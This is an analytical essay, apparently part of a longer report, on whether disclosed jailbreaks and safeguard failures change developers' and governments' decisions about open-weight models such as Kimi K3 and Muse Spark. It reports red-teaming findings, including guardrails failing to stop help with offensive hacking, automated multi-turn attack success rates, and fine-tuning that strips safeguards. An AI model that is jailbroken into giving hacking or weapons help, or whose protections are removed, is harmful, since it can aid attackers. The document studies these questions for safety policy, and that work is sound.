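Altman announced the second postponement on 11 July, a few days before the new launch date, writing that OpenAI needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. He explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025). Aidan Clark of OpenAI likewise said "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired from service, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely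 over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August, after a delay of about three weeks, as reported in Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

None of these statements mentions a jailbreak. The timing makes a connection possible, because the UK AI Security Institute was finding universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent during the same weeks, and OpenAI was fixing them. Seeing outsiders repeatedly break its biology safeguards could have led OpenAI to take another look at a model it couldn't patch, but it doesn't seem to have drawn that connection in public.

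Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's open-weight model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". This is the clearest documented link between attacks on an open-weight model and the decision to publish it, and the results favoured publication. The team changed the model's weights rather than searching for jailbreak prompts.

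On the day of the release, OpenAI announced a public red-teaming challenge with $500,000 in prizes for people who found new safety problems in the smaller model. The findings could help OpenAI train its next model and help other developers test theirs, but they couldn't fix copies people had already downloaded. OpenAI could have run the contest earlier on a hosted version. That would have tested the model's resistance to prompts while OpenAI could still act on the results, though it would have delayed the launch further.

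### Moonshot publishes K3 on schedule

Kimi K3 comes closest to a direct test of whether publishing safeguard failures stops an open release. On 23 July 2026, British and American government testers published an assessment that found the model's guardrails had failed to prevent offensive hacking (Forkast, 2026). Moonshot had not yet released the weights and could have delayed. It published them four days later, "as promised" (Willison, 2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

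Moonshot may already have known what the testers found. Forkast describes K3 as designed to allow help with developing exploits. If so, the testers reported a choice the company had already made. They also needed little jailbreaking, because K3 refused so few requests. Still, the finding gave a developer inclined to wait an obvious occasion to do so.

Three months later, Moonshot did limit a release by cutting security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it didn't want to advance the frontier of hacking ability, a concern about what the model can do, whether or not anyone has to jailbreak it first.

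The July assessment may have played a part. It drew public attention to K3's hacking ability, and K3.1 Pro refused nearly all of FAR.AI's direct harmful requests, whereas K3 had done little to stop the government testers. The testers used different requests, so the results don't measure an improvement. Moonshot may have worked on refusals as well as ability, but any such work didn't make K3.1 Pro hard to jailbreak.

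### What Meta kept back

Meta has explained its reasoning more fully than most developers of open-weight models. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted service. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that public access would materially help someone cause serious harm. With safeguards in place, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and launched the model.

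Those safeguards included refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. Only the refusals would have been released with the weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes Meta's resulting judgement that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Meta withheld the weights because the model was acceptable only with protections around it, which is the same problem that jailbreaks expose. But Meta based the decision on its own tests of the model's knowledge, and no outside disclosure prompted it.

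In the same report, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 81.7% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. On requests for help with cyberattacks, Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate of the four, at 9.0%. An outside team of human red-teamers also found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta patched most of them in its Meta AI product before launch. For this hosted model, newly found jailbreaks led to fixes but didn't stop the release.

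In October Meta published the weights of a related model, Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise their own considerations, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement describes the safeguards as strong but gives no figures. It refers readers to the model card and promises a full evaluation report "soon". If that report reveals problems, Meta will not be able to change the copies people have already downloaded, as it could with a hosted model.

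The announcement also encourages developers to fine-tune the model, so it matters a great deal whether Meta's thresholds cover altered copies.

Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons. "Security" could cover anything from misuse to rivals copying the model, so his explanation can't count as evidence about jailbreaks.

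Other developers' published tests vary widely. Google reported "minimal policy violations" in its model card for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from 2025, but gave no attack success rate. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. In a *Nature* paper that September, it acknowledged that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous content and that fine-tuning could weaken its protections. The paper came eight months too late to affect the release, but it was useful to researchers and to companies hosting the model.

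### Why a jailbreak changes so little

The near absence of influence makes sense if developers already expect people to get past an open model's refusals. The invented figures in the earlier worked comparison gave an attacker a 1% chance of bypassing a well-guarded closed model and a 90% chance with an open one. Suppose someone now publishes a jailbreak that works every time. If nothing else changes, the added harm from the closed model rises a hundredfold. For the open model it rises by about 11%, because

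1.00 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.11.

A developer who has thought this through should pay little attention to a new jailbreak of its open model and a lot to what the model can do without refusals. OpenAI, Moonshot and Meta have explained their release decisions in roughly this way. All three cited dangerous abilities, and Altman and Clark added that the release would be permanent.

A developer that hadn't thought this through might still learn from a jailbreak. If it believed its refusal training would withstand attacks, a public failure should change its mind. A jailbreak that also works on other companies' closed models adds a harm that the calculation leaves out.

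The public record is also biased towards releases that went ahead. A company that drops a plan to publish weights has no reason to announce it, let alone to say that a jailbreak was the cause. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would publish the weights. If the weights never appear, outsiders may not find out why.

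### What a government order can reach

The US order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5 was a licence requirement (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It worked within hours because every request went through servers that Anthropic could switch off or tell its partners to switch off.

On the day Muse Spark Open was released, seven companies hosted the model and four sites offered its weights for download. If the same order applied to this model, the government could require the American companies among them to stop, but it couldn't reach someone who had already copied the weights onto two Mac Studios, which Meta says are enough to run the model.

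Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes a similar case for banning models that fail a safety review. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or use them through a large cloud company, and US law can reach both. MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun control, which can improve public safety without disarming every criminal. MacCarthy thinks the real gap is overseas, where only cooperation with other countries, especially China, would help.

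The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would be futile because published weights are "shared globally in minutes". The largest models take longer to share. Kimi K3's weights are 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. That is still far less time than any government has needed to assess a model and issue an order.

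Both sides are partly right because they have different attackers in mind. A ban would deter casual users and stop most businesses from building products on the model, but a ransomware group or a foreign intelligence service needs only one copy of the weights. Such groups could do some of the worst damage, so a ban after publication would have most of its drawbacks and few of its benefits. Any review would therefore have to happen before the weights are released.

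### Whether the rules count jailbreaks

Governments have written or proposed several rules relevant to open weights, but few depend on how easily people can jailbreak a model.

| Rule or proposal | Treatment of open weights | Does jailbreak resistance count? |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 (since dropped) | Excluded | No |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Reportedly left out of the review that followed | Not for the threshold, which depends on hacking ability |
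| US order on Fable 5, 12 June 2026 | Not covered | Yes, since a jailbreak prompted it |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Exempt once public | Not in the reported terms |
| EU AI Act | Covered if the model poses systemic risk | Indirectly, through required adversarial testing |

The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of certain closed models but made a broad exception for weights that a developer had released publicly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this combination. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

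Trump issued his executive order on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, so it can't have been a response to that model's jailbreak. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified test of hacking ability within 60 days and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises them to allow for this in their schedules. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any power to license models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening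 Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

The scheme addresses jailbreaks mainly through promises that companies make. When the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its models and safeguards so they could test both before a broad release. A developer of open weights could make the same promise, but it would be less useful because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards that officials tested.

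In early August, reports emerged that the new review would exclude open-weight models made by US companies. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy writes that the exclusion apparently covers Chinese open models too, and attributes it partly to a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Because the text is secret, outsiders can't check whether Chinese models are covered.

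Under either reading, the timing suggests that jailbreaks have not pushed Washington towards controlling open weights. Officials worked out the review in the two months after the order on Fable 5, while their own testers were finding that K3's safeguards didn't work. The officials then exempted at least some of the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

Officials had considered restricting open-weight models instead. In July, Chow reported growing speculation about limits, which would aim to address national security risks and the popularity of Chinese models (*Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, 2026). MacCarthy describes the threatened export controls on Chinese models as retaliation for alleged distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival company's model. Neither Chow nor MacCarthy discusses jailbreaks much.

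Any future US licensing scheme would also face a constitutional question, because courts haven't settled whether weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into a licensing regime regardless.

China's commerce ministry proposed draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne reported that the controls would apply to companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API. The US order on Fable 5 did almost the reverse, treating foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. China's draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim, but the exemption for public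 technology doesn't depend on how well the technology's safeguards work.

The EU comes closest to legally requiring jailbreak resistance. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but Constantin notes that this exemption doesn't cover frontier models. Developers of models with systemic risk must carry out and document adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further: it calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and lets developers take account of how they plan to release the model.

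Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum attack success rate, so a developer could report that jailbreaks usually work on an open model and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable because the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. That argument is sensible for a weak model, but for a strong one, regulators would have to decide what "reducing" a risk means when users can undo the reduction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight regulation, concludes that current frameworks aren't equipped for the risks of such models.

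### Holding weights back, or driving users to them

Disclosed jailbreaks do not appear to have made developers or governments more reluctant to release open weights. Moonshot released K3, open-weight models were exempted from the US review, and Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights because of the model's abilities, not because of a jailbreak. Disclosure has interrupted access to a hosted model at least once, when Fable 5 was taken offline for 19 days over a single narrow finding.

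The opposite prediction is that action against closed models will drive users to open ones, since nobody else can switch off a model that runs on a customer's own machines. After the order on Fable 5, the law firm Steptoe warned readers in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* not to let anything critical depend on one tool. Customers could follow that advice by adding an open-weight model, but a second closed model is usually easier to set up. Anthropic kept all its other models running throughout, so a customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 without changing supplier.

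Much of the commentary that seems to support this prediction is about restricting open models, and it doesn't show what users do when a government restricts a closed one. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would redirect the world towards Chinese models. The July industry letter gave a similar warning about driving innovation overseas.

The prediction is most convincing for customers outside the United States. The order was based on nationality, so a hospital in Denmark learned that its access could depend on a dispute between an American company and the US government. Some countries already build national models on open weights, and Consensus Drift counts six such projects that wholly or partly used models from the French company Mistral. It's reasonable to expect more after June, but that is a guess about countries' motives.

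Commentators claim that the order drove people to open weights, but no company appears to have published the usage figures that could help test this. Hosting companies know how many requests each open model received before 12 June, during the suspension and after 1 July. If customers moved, traffic from Fable 5's heaviest users should have shifted to open models and stayed there after Fable returned. Comparisons that extend past Kimi K3's launch later in July would be harder to interpret, because people also switch to a model simply because it is new and good.
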